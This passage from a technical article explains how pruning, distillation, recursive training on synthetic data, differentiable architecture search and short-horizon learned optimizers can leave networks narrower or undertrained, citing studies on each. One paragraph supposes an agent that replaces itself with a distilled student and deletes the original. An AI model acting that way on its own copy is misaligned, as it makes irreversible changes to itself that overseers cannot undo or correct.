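A broader calibration set often helps. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that became poor at reading charts because its calibration set consisted mainly of natural images, so the experts it used for charts were rarely active and received low scores. A mixed calibration set recovered 13.9 points on a chart-reading test without a substantial loss elsewhere. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) describes a milder case. Calibration on mathematics preserved a model's mathematical reasoning, but the model did 2.2% worse on a broad science test than when it was calibrated on its pretraining data. Calibration on text the model had generated itself,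 including its reasoning, worked best.

Engineers can usually undo all of this because they still have the original model. The pruned copy is harder to repair without it. Jha found that light retraining recovered about half of what aggressive pruning had lost. Pruning also doesn't necessarily reduce the total resources in use. Dong and colleagues ran their half-size model, which had lost experts, in the same amount of memory as the full one and could process about three times as much text per second.

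### Distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. A language model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities. Engineers often soften these by dividing the scores by a temperature T greater than 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens j.

If three tokens score 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A temperature of 2 gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. These softer probabilities give the student more information about how the teacher ranks the less likely answers.

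If p is the teacher's softened distribution and q is the student's, a common loss is

L = T² × the average over prompts x in D of Σ pᵢ(x) log(pᵢ(x)/qᵢ(x)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The factor T² keeps the size of the training updates roughly constant when engineers change the temperature. D is the set of prompts they chose.

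The loss contains no term for prompts outside D. If D consists of English questions, a student that answers Korean questions perfectly has the same loss as one that answers them with nonsense. A student that starts from random weights will learn only as much Korean as it can pick up from English. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher may keep its Korean, since the loss doesn't penalize it, but may lose some if training changes weights that the two languages share. A student with fewer parameters than its teacher probably has less capacity for abilities that the prompts don't exercise.

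### Whether a suppressed ability reaches the student

The student's starting weights matter even when the prompts cover the ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started from random weights, and the other from the weights of the bilingual model. Both ended up almost indistinguishable from their teacher. But when the researchers trained all three models on some Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the teacher.

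Judging by how little retraining it needed, the quick student's Korean was mostly hidden rather than lost. This is a common problem with unlearning, which is training that tries to remove one ability from a model and leave the rest. Developers would like to use it to remove dangerous knowledge, for example, but a little further training often brings the knowledge back.

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to the bilingual model. One raises the model's error on Korean while keeping its error on English low, another pushes its Korean predictions towards random guessing, and the third disrupts its internal activity on Korean text. The researchers then distilled each resulting model into a student that started with random weights. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had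 never seen Korean. The same held when the researchers suppressed multiplication and division in a model and kept addition and subtraction, although the effect was weaker for one method, which had also separated the two skills less well in the teacher.

So a suppressed ability mostly does not reach the student. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, so they lost the ability without losing capacity. But the distillation text included Korean, so the experiment tests whether a teacher's outputs pass on a hidden ability. It doesn't directly test an ability that the prompts never call for, though a student would presumably learn even less of that.

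Distilling into a completely new network takes a lot of computing, so the study also tested mixing noise into the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made the suppressed ability harder to recover but increased the computing needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as training a new model on filtered data and needed 60% to 80% as much computing.

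Lee and colleagues also tried a version of this method on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a model Google had already trained. The method made the knowledge harder to recover, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5% on average. The researchers suspect the drop was a side effect of distilling on far too little text, only 0.015% as much as the model's original training had used.

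An agent that replaced itself with a student trained on its recent work would run a similar risk. The student might do that work just as well but lack skills the work hadn't required. If the agent had also deleted the original, it could not recover those skills with a little retraining, the way the bilingual model could.

### Training on one's own outputs

A model can also become narrower without becoming smaller if each generation learns from the previous one's outputs. Researchers call this model collapse. The simplest example is repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to samples drawn from the previous fit.

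Suppose the first distribution has mean μ and variance σ². Draw n samples, calculate their average x̄, and estimate the variance by maximum likelihood, which means taking the average squared distance of the samples from x̄. This estimate tends to be too low, because x̄ lies closer to the samples than the true mean does:

average of (xᵢ − x̄)² = average of (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right is σ² on average, and the second is σ²/n. The expected estimate is therefore σ² × (n − 1)/n. Each further round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds the fraction left is ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ. With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining expected variance, and about 37% of the original is left after 100 rounds.

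Rare cases disappear first. In the original distribution, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. After the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about 0.1% of new samples would be that far from the mean, assuming the mean has not changed.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the fitted variance still goes to zero. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, the average variance doesn't change, but a run with one of each ends up with 75% of its starting variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance of a typical run shrinks.

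Larger samples can help, because a round with M samples loses only 1/M of the expected variance. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance survives if the sum of 1/M over all rounds is finite, which requires the sample size to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

### Keeping the original data

All of these calculations assume that each generation discards the previous generation's data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the internet accumulate instead, and they tested what difference this makes. They trained small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, they trained the next model only on this new collection, and in the other they added it to all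 the earlier data.

When the new stories replaced the old, the models' error on real test stories rose with each generation, and by the eighth even a model with 125 million parameters was producing words such as "possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so a third version used equally large collections of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that both the amount of data and keeping the original stories mattered.

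Results for other kinds of model were similar but not quite as good. A model that generates the shapes of molecules held steady over eight generations of accumulated data. A model that generates faces ended up producing a single kind of face when its data were replaced. It did much better when the data accumulated, though its error still rose slowly. Its faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Similarly, the networks that Hooker and colleagues pruned lost the most accuracy on unusual photographs.

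Gerstgrasser and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation for linear models. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the i-th round adds error in proportion to 1/i², because the new data make up a shrinking share of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded.

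The same is true of the bell curve. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that if n real samples stay in the pool and every fit uses the whole pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times its true value. With n = 100, this minimum is 98%, however many rounds follow and however much synthetic data they add.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing in real data solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even with mixed data. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that researchers define collapse in several ways, and that the same experiment can count as collapse under one definition but not another. For example, an error that rises and then levels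 off counts as collapse if the word means doing worse than a model trained only on real data, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

Keeping the original data also can't supply information those data lacked. If the first 100 samples gave a poor estimate of the mean, later rounds of synthetic data will not correct it. Turgeman and Tirer show that correcting it requires fresh real data. Any fixed share of real data in each new batch is enough for the estimates to eventually converge to the true values, even if nobody can tell the real samples from the synthetic ones. But once more than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly as the synthetic share rises.

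## Architecture search that chooses networks with too little in them

Neural architecture search comes earlier than pruning, which starts from a trained network. An algorithm proposes designs, scores them and keeps those that score well. Each design specifies the number of layers, the operation each layer performs and how the layers connect. Engineers can set the search to favor small or fast networks, and they usually get one. But one popular method often returned networks with far too little in them, even when engineers hadn't set it to favor small ones.

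### Asking for a faster network

*MnasNet* (2018) describes a search for image classifiers that run quickly on phones. Its score combines accuracy with latency, the time the network takes to process an image. For a design m, the score is

accuracy(m) × (latency(m) / T)^(−0.07),

where T is a target latency, 75 milliseconds in the main experiment. The engineers had noticed that doubling latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and they wanted two designs that differ in this way to score about the same. This requires 1.05 × 2ʷ = 1, which gives an exponent w of about −0.07.

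Doubling the latency therefore multiplies the score by about 0.95. A design that runs twice as fast scores higher as long as it loses less than 4.7% of its accuracy, so a drop from 75% to 71.5% would still raise its score.

Two of the resulting networks were 75.2% accurate at 78 milliseconds and 76.7% accurate at 103 milliseconds, and the formula gives both a score of 75.0. NASNet-A, an earlier network from a search that ignored latency, was 74.0% accurate but took 183 milliseconds, so it scores 69.5. MobileNetV2, which was designed by hand, was 72.0% accurate at 75 milliseconds and scores 72.0.

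The faster of the two new networks has 3.9 million parameters, more than MobileNetV2's 3.4 million, because the score penalizes running time but not size. The engineers chose to accept any loss of accuracy in exchange for speed when they wrote the scoring formula.

### How DARTS chooses a design

Training every candidate separately takes a lot of computing. Two early searches used 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to design image classifiers. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reduced this to a few GPU-days by training all the candidates together in a single search network.

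Differentiable architecture search (DARTS) designs a small module called a cell, which engineers stack to make a full network. Each connection inside the cell applies one operation to its input. The candidate operations include convolutions, which apply learned filters to an image; pooling, which summarizes neighbouring values; skip connections, which copy their input; and a zero operation, which outputs only zeros. Only the convolutions have parameters.

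The method works as follows:

1. Every connection runs all the candidate operations and adds up their outputs, giving each operation a share. The algorithm calculates the shares from adjustable numbers called architecture weights, in the same way that a language model converts its scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1. If a connection has three candidates with architecture weights of 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 58%, 21% and 21%.
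2. The algorithm adjusts the architecture weights slightly to reduce the network's error on validation data, which it keeps separate from the training data.
3. It adjusts the ordinary weights, such as those in the convolutions, to reduce the error on the training data. It then alternates between these two updates.
4. At the end, it keeps the two strongest incoming connections at each point in the cell, and on each of them only the non-zero operation with the largest share.
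5. Engineers build a larger network from the finished cell and train it from scratch.

Ideally, DARTS would fully retrain the ordinary weights before each change to the architecture weights. That would take too long, so it approximates the retraining with a single training step. The approach worked well at first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network had a test error of 2.76% with 3.3 million parameters.

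However, the algorithm scores only the mixture. The fourth step deletes most of the operations at once, and the search has never measured how well the remaining design works alone.

### Cells full of skip connections

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Zela, Elsken and colleagues tested DARTS on four simplified sets of candidate operations, S1 to S4. In S1, each connection had its own pair of operations, the two that earlier DARTS runs had ranked highest. S2 offered a convolution or a skip connection everywhere, and S3 added the zero operation. S4 offered a convolution or random noise, which no good design should include.

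DARTS did badly on all four search spaces. Skip connections dominated the cells in S1 to S3, and in S4 the algorithm chose noise for five of eight operations. The table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 for DARTS and for two remedies, stopping the search early and randomly masking parts of the images and the network during the search.

| Candidates | Error (%), standard | Error (%), early stop | Error (%), masking | Parameters (millions), standard | Parameters (millions), masking |
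|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4.66 | 3.05 | 3.07 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| S2 | 4.42 | 3.41 | 3.61 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| S3 | 4.12 | 3.71 | 4.03 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| S4 | 6.95 | 4.17 | 3.53 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The standard search produced smaller, worse networks than the masked search. Masking helped little in S3 because one of the three runs still ended with a small, inaccurate network.

This did not show in the scores during the search. In S4, the standard search network reached 86.5% validation accuracy and the masked one only 74.6%, though part of the gap is probably because masking makes the task harder. A fifth set of candidates allowed only 81 designs, so Zela and colleagues could evaluate all of them beforehand. DARTS got close to the best design, but after about 40 passes through the data it selected worse ones, even though the search network's validation error did not rise.

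### Two explanations

Zela and colleagues linked the failure to curvature, which Optimal Brain Damage uses to rank individual weights. Here it measures how sharply the validation error rises as the architecture weights change. Across 24 designs from S1, the largest curvature had a correlation of 0.87 with the final network's test error.

A likely reason is the sudden deletion at the end, which can change the shares on a connection from 58%, 21% and 21% to 100%, 0% and 0%. If the error is nearly flat around the mixture, the deletion does little harm, but if the error rises steeply, the final design may be much worse than the mixture. Zela and colleagues found no large drop in accuracy at this step when curvature was low. Their early-stopping rule ends the search when the smoothed curvature has risen by more than a third in five passes through the data, and returns the design from before the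 rise. The rule lowered the average test error in all 12 combinations of four candidate sets and three image datasets.

Curvature helps predict when a design will be bad, but it doesn't explain why the bad designs contain so many skip connections. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* that the size of an operation's architecture weight is a poor measure of its value, and that skip connections get large weights even when the search network is working well.

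Suppose that all the connections in a cell estimate the same ideal output, m. A skip connection passes on its input x, and a convolution turns x into c. If the skip connection has share p, the error of the mixture is p(x − m) + (1 − p)(c − m). If the two errors are uncorrelated, with variances A for the skip connection and B for the convolution, the variance of the mixture is

p²A + (1 − p)²B,

which is smallest when p = B / (A + B). With A = 1 and B = 3, the skip connection gets 75% and the variance is 0.75. Without the convolution it would be 1, so the convolution is useful despite its small share. DARTS would nevertheless delete it, because it keeps only the operation with the largest share.

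This also explains why a longer search can make things worse. The input x is already the combined output of earlier connections, so it gets closer to the ideal output as the search network improves. A single convolution doesn't get as close, so the skip connection's share grows. Wang and colleagues observed this, and also tested the assumption that the connections estimate the same thing. Swapping two connections in every cell of a trained search network reduced its accuracy only from 88.4% to 81.1%, while swapping layers in a network without skip connections reduced it from 92.7% to 9.8%.

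In S2, the skip connection had the larger architecture weight on 12 of 14 connections. But when the researchers fixed one operation at a time and retrained the rest of the network, the convolution was the better choice on half of them.

They then changed only how they selected operations from the search network. On each connection, they removed one operation at a time and kept the one whose removal reduced accuracy the most. They retrained the network briefly before moving to the next connection. The test error fell from 4.85% to 2.79% in S2 and from 7.20% to 2.64% in S4. Retraining accounts for some of the benefit. On the original DARTS candidates, adding it to the old selection rule reduced the error from 3.00% to 2.85%, and the new rule reduced it further to 2.61%.

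Holding all the architecture weights equal throughout the search gave errors of 2.59% in S2 and 2.58% in S4, so learning those weights apparently contributed nothing there.

Other explanations concern competition between operations. According to *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025), skip connections get ahead early because they need no training, while convolutions start with random filters. The operations' shares on each connection must also add up to 100%, so a gain for one is a loss for the others. *LP-NAS* (2026) describes Fair DARTS, a variant intended to remove the unfair advantage from this competition.

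These causes can all operate together, but Wang and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that the collapse comes from a scoring error and not from a bias toward smaller networks. DARTS's objective does not reward small size, and the same search networks yielded better designs with more convolutions once the researchers measured each operation's contribution directly. The reduction is therefore a mistake, since the final network does worse on the task the search was choosing it for. It is easy to reverse until someone discards the search network, which still contains all the operations. An outside optimizer makes the mistake, because the network being designed has no part in the decision.

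### Whether the problem persists

Researchers have proposed many remedies, but the original method still fails. In *MIDAS*, Subbotko (2026) ran DARTS for 100 passes through the data, twice the usual number, and it again filled its cells with skip connections. Subbotko's method, which calculates the architecture weights separately for each image, remained stable. On NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 designs with known accuracies, standard DARTS chooses a network that is 54.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the best available reaches 94.4%. With the search settings from *MIDAS*, DARTS averaged 89.0%, so much of this failure depends on the settings. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, still lists overreliance on skip connections among the problems that many recent variants try to solve.

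The bias can also appear in searches that don't use mixtures. *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm that proposes complete designs and scores them with weights from a shared network. In early runs, the scores favoured designs with skip connections and empty connections. The researchers corrected for this by hand, shifting half of the probability of choosing a skip connection and 55% of the probability of choosing an empty one to the other operations. Without this correction, the search found better designs than the ones it selected.

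They also tried giving the shared network six extra training steps for each candidate before scoring it. Across 24 pairs of searches, the average number of convolutions in the chosen cell rose from 4.00 to 5.13 out of a possible six, and validation accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points. The best design each search encountered was hardly better than before, so the extra training had mainly helped the search choose among the designs it encountered. This is what one would expect if inaccurate scores had caused the earlier preference for skip connections.

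### Searches run by language models

Language models can write new network designs as code instead of choosing from a fixed list of operations. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model writes an initial design and marks the parts that a conventional search may replace. The combination beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. Such a system could still make the same scoring errors as a conventional search.

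Architecture search doesn't always collapse to skip connections, though. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models ran 1,773 experiments on a component of text-processing networks. The five designs the researchers selected for large-scale tests tended to add parallel paths, with gates controlling how much each path contributes. Two of the designs set a minimum share for important paths so that their contribution can't shrink to nothing.

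ASI-Arch trains each candidate separately, which avoids the errors of shared weights but takes far more computation. The first stage alone, which used models of 20 million parameters, took about 10,000 GPU-hours. The researchers then retested about 150 of the 1,350 successful candidates at 340 million parameters, and 105 of them achieved state-of-the-art results at that size.

*LLM-NAS* (2025) reports a different bias in a language model used for architecture search. The model's proposals clustered in a narrow range of accuracy and latency, even when the prompt asked for a variety of latencies, so the search missed good designs outside that range. This is a lack of variety, not a tendency to choose networks with too little in them.

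Some agents choose smaller networks, with good reason given their scores. In Autoresearch, an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the training code of a separate, much smaller model (Fortune, 2026). One user's account, *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch*, describes an agent that replaced a model of 30.7 million parameters with one of 11.5 million. Each training run lasted five minutes, enough for 3,274 steps with the small model but only 21 with the large one. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that a team of agents with the same time limit rejected a wider model because the extra computing per step outweighed the benefit of greater capacity. The smaller models were better after five minutes, though a longer run might favour larger ones.

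Agents can also make a model much smaller when asked to. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a search for the model with the fewest parameters that kept prediction error within 1.05 bits per byte of text found one with 18.94 million. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 2.0, the search found one with 0.69 million. The reduction depended on the objective. Another search started from a program optimized for few parameters, but its objective was shorter training. It reduced the time needed to reach the required quality by 21.1% and increased the number of parameters by 24.6%.

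## Learned optimizers that stop learning too early

The Autoresearch agent judged each change by five minutes of training, which favors small models that learn quickly. Researchers who search for better training methods face a similar problem, because they usually score each candidate on short runs. The method that does best in a short run often takes steps too small for a long one. A network trained with such a method keeps all its parameters and uses as much computing as before, but almost stops improving.

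### How an outer process tunes an optimizer

Here, an optimizer is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. The simplest is gradient descent, which calculates how the error changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error. The step size, or learning rate, determines how far they move. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy. Small steps make training slow, while large ones can make the weights jump around or diverge.

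People designed the most widely used optimizers, including Adam, its variant AdamW, and Muon. In a learned optimizer, an outer process tunes some or all of the rule:

1. It trains an inner network with the current rule for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.
2. It scores the rule by the inner network's error, either at the end or averaged over the run.
3. It adjusts the rule to improve the score, and repeats.

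The outer process may need thousands of these rounds, so researchers have often used horizons of a few hundred steps, even for rules they hoped to use in much longer runs. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that such short horizons produce step sizes that are far too small. The problem is in the rule, whereas in loss of plasticity the network itself becomes harder to train.

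### The best step size for a single step

Wu and colleagues analyzed a simple model called the noisy quadratic. Each weight θᵢ has its best value at zero, and its curvature hᵢ determines how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away. At each step, the optimizer sees a loss whose minimum is at a random point cᵢ instead of zero. This point has mean zero and variance σᵢ², and it represents the randomness of the batch. If Aᵢ is the average of θᵢ², the expected loss is

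L = ½ Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ + σᵢ²).

Training can reduce Aᵢ but not σᵢ². The gradient is hᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ), so a step of size α changes the weight to

(1 − αhᵢ)θᵢ + αhᵢcᵢ.

The random point is independent of the weight, so squaring and averaging gives the new value of Aᵢ:

(1 − αhᵢ)²Aᵢ + α²hᵢ²σᵢ².

The first term shrinks as the weight approaches its best value, and the second is the noise that the step adds. To find the step size that most reduces the expected loss, substitute this into L and set the derivative with respect to α to zero:

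Σ hᵢ²(1 − αhᵢ)Aᵢ = α Σ hᵢ³σᵢ².

Solving for α gives

α = Σ hᵢ²Aᵢ / Σ hᵢ³(Aᵢ + σᵢ²).

An optimizer that uses this formula at every step is greedy because it optimizes only for the next step. The curvature is squared in the numerator and cubed in the denominator, so high-curvature directions largely determine the step size.

Suppose two directions have curvatures h of 1 and 0.01. Wu and colleagues set each noise variance to 1/h in their example, and doing the same here gives variances of 1 and 100. If the weights start at 1 and 10, each direction contributes 0.5 to the excess loss, the part that training can remove. The steep direction contributes 1 to the numerator and the shallow one 0.01, and the greedy step size is about 0.50.

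After ten steps, the optimizer has removed most of the excess loss in the steep direction, and large steps there would mainly add noise. The greedy step size is now only 0.09, but the shallow direction still has 96% of its excess loss. The table compares the greedy schedule with a patient one, which keeps the step size at 0.5 for 400 steps and then uses the greedy formula for the last 100.

| Steps taken | Greedy: next step size | Greedy: excess loss | Patient: excess loss |
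|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The greedy schedule looks better in any test shorter than about 50 steps, but after 500 steps its excess loss is about 27 times that of the patient schedule. At each step, the shallow weight moves 0.5% of the way to its best value with a step size of 0.5, but only 0.02% with a step size of 0.02. The patient schedule can leave noise in the steep direction for 400 steps because it can remove most of that noise quickly at the end, whereas the greedy schedule cannot quickly make up the progress it missed in the shallow direction.

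This bias requires both noise and unequal curvatures. With a single direction, the formula becomes α = A / (h(A + σ²)). Wu and colleagues prove that this greedy choice is optimal for a run of any length. Without noise, greedy choices of step size and momentum (how much of the previous step to carry over) are also optimal on a quadratic.

Other greedy choices can go wrong even without noise. *Adaptive Gradient Geometry with Memory* (Pepa, Marashli and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a version that uses only the sign of each part of the gradient. Both methods adjust their direction to account for the previous step. In one example, the loss starts at 9.25, and a first step by the sign method reduces it to 0.14, while gradient descent reduces it only to 0.99. But after the best available second step, the run that started with the sign method has about four times the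 loss of the other. The first step also affects the direction that the optimizer stores, and in this example the sign method's first step makes the second less effective.

### Short horizons in practice

Wu and colleagues first tested schedules on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. A schedule optimized for the loss after 250 steps reached a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule reached 63.86, which was worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed step size and momentum. The optimized schedule kept the step size high for about 50 steps and then lowered it. When they removed the noise, the greedy and optimized schedules matched.

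They then trained a small network to read handwritten digits. The outer process tuned the starting step size and its decay rate, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. When they trained the network for 20,000 steps with each schedule, the schedule tuned on 100 steps produced a final training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the schedule tuned on 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller, but the network with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained.

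In another experiment, the outer process adjusted the step size and momentum during training by looking five steps ahead. On both the digits and CIFAR-10, the step size soon became tiny, whatever its starting value. Using the same batch for all five steps, which removes the noise from the lookahead, instead made the step size so large that training was unstable.

Reducing the step size improved the short-run score, but it was a mistake because the researchers would want an optimizer that performs well in long runs. An engineer who notices that training has stalled can easily raise the step size again, and the only loss is the time and computing spent on the slow steps.

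### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Evolution involves a similar trade-off. A population can't adapt without mutations, but most mutations that have an effect are harmful. The harm comes at once, while a useful mutation may take many generations to appear. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether natural selection finds the mutation rate that is best in the long run.

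They used Avida, a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions each. A program that evolved the ability to perform any of 77 logic operations could run faster, and so reproduce faster. They first tested 15 constant mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation. They ran each rate 50 times for about 15,000 generations, and the best was about 4.6.

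They then let each program carry its own mutation rate, which its offspring inherited with small random changes. In populations that started with a rate of 0.001, the rate stayed below a hundredth of the best constant rate. In those that started at 10, it fell to the best constant rate and then far below it. On a scale where each point is a factor of ten in fitness relative to the original program, populations with the best constant rate averaged 14.45. Populations with evolving rates averaged 4.61 if they started high and 1.23 if they started low.

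Clune and colleagues showed why by having programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. In the earlier experiments with constant rates, the lowest rate had also produced the fittest populations for the first 50 generations, and the best long-term rate took the lead only after about 230 generations.

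The researchers suspected that the result depended on fitness valleys, where a program must pass through less fit forms to reach a fitter one. They tested this in a simpler world where they could set the valley's width. Mutation rates evolved close to the best value when there was no valley or a narrow one, but fell orders of magnitude below it when the valley was wide.

In further competitions of 250 runs each, a lineage with a quarter of the best mutation rate took over in 24 runs when all the programs started on the same side of a valley. It never took over when one member of the other lineage started on the far side. A program already across the valley benefits from its high mutation rate without waiting for a rare mutation. The decline in mutation rates also reinforces itself, because a population with a lower rate must wait longer for the next useful mutation, which gives even lower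 rates more time to spread.

According to *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model*, Earl and Deem found that faster or more drastic environmental change favored larger mutations in simulated proteins. But when Clune and colleagues changed the environment in the main version of Avida, the mutation rates still evolved too low.

Natural selection has no long-term plan for slower adaptation to undermine. The slowdown is a side-effect loss, since selection depends on which programs are reproducing now and not on what their descendants could have become.

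### Learned optimizers with longer horizons

Learned optimizers have improved considerably since 2018, partly because researchers found ways around the short horizon. One way is to score complete training runs, which takes a lot of computing. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this in *VeLO*, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one month of work by one of Google's AI chips). They scored the optimizer only on the loss at the end of each run, first with runs of up to 20,000 steps and later up to 200,000.

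On 83 small test tasks, VeLO beat every hand-designed optimizer for which the researchers had tuned only the learning rate. On more than 85% of the tasks, it beat the best of 1,000 settings of a stronger baseline. VeLO learned to raise its step size quickly at the start and lower it gradually later. The loss fell sharply just before the end of a run, but it sometimes leveled off or rose partway through, much as the patient schedule produces a higher loss early on.

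VeLO's advantage shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps. In one task, predicting the properties of materials, VeLO was far better than a tuned baseline for up to about 150,000 steps, but its results got worse in runs of 200,000 or more. VeLO also needs to know the length of the run in advance and has difficulty continuing past the planned end. Metz and colleagues compared several ways of continuing on 620 tasks, and simply carrying on was the worst in 52% of them. VeLO also fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters, much larger than almost all the models it had been trained on.

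An approach that needs less compute is to leave the step size out of the learned rule. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) tuned an update rule in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tiny-image tasks, using runs of only 100 to 2,000 steps. The rule still worked in a 50,000-step run on ImageNet, where it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. It also outperformed well-tuned AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used for tuning.

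Celo2's user chooses the step size, and a standard schedule lowers it over the run, so these results do not show that short horizons are harmless. Moudgil and colleagues report that an earlier version, which learned the schedule as well, did not generalize to large tasks. An optimizer can apparently learn from short runs which direction to move the weights in, but such runs are a poor guide to when it should take smaller steps.

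Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, introduce ELO, a method for lengthening the runs without computing each one in full. Normally the outer process starts every run with random weights, so it spends much of its computing on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. ELO saves the network at the point where its loss was lowest and starts most later runs from there. On its own, this made the tuning unstable, because the optimizer faced late stages of training before it had learned to make reliable updates. ELO therefore has the optimizer imitate Adam or Muon at first, then gradually phases out the imitation.

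An older learned optimizer trained an image classifier to 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet with ELO and 32.1% without it, while AdamW reached 74.0%. Much of ELO's benefit comes from imitation, which on its own helped substantially in a separate test on a small language model. Adding the saved starting points helped further, and this extra benefit grew later in training, as expected if the starting points correct a short-horizon bias.

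The version of ELO based on Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon performed best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues conclude that their optimizers still transfer less well to larger models than strong hand-designed ones do.

### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

Researchers have also used an outer process to find rules for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An early example, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), used only toy environments to find a rule that still had some success on Atari video games.

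Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale with DiscoRL, a system in which a neural network determines how agents should change their behavior and predictions in response to experience. Many agents learn with this network in different games, and the outer process adjusts the network to improve their performance. One version, discovered on 57 Atari games, also trained agents in two collections of games outside its training set. A later version, Disco103, was discovered using those collections as well. DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best existing rules on several benchmarks and worked for agents with more parameters and more training data than those used to discover it.

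*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the agents used to discover DiscoRL each had 20 million to 200 million steps to learn. Gaspard tested Disco103 on agents that learned for only 4 million steps, with small networks and lists of numbers as input instead of images. Disco103 did worse than DQN, an older hand-designed method, on four of six games and better on the other two, including Qbert. Its average Qbert score rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after 4 million, so an earlier test would have underestimated Disco103.

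Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, found a similar reversal when they used Disco103 to train simulated robots to navigate alongside others that were also learning. A hand-designed method was ahead after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 overtook it when they extended training to about 1.05 million steps. A rule with a short-horizon bias would more likely start well and then fall behind.

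Learning can also continue after a run exceeds the horizon. Gaspard discovered a new rule using agents that lived for at most 1 million steps. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed arm up to a target height, agents using this rule almost always failed after 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned to reach the target after 4 million. The rule was still worse than DQN on all six games, which could be due to the short lifetimes, but also to too little training or too narrow a range of games.

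### How long the horizon needs to be

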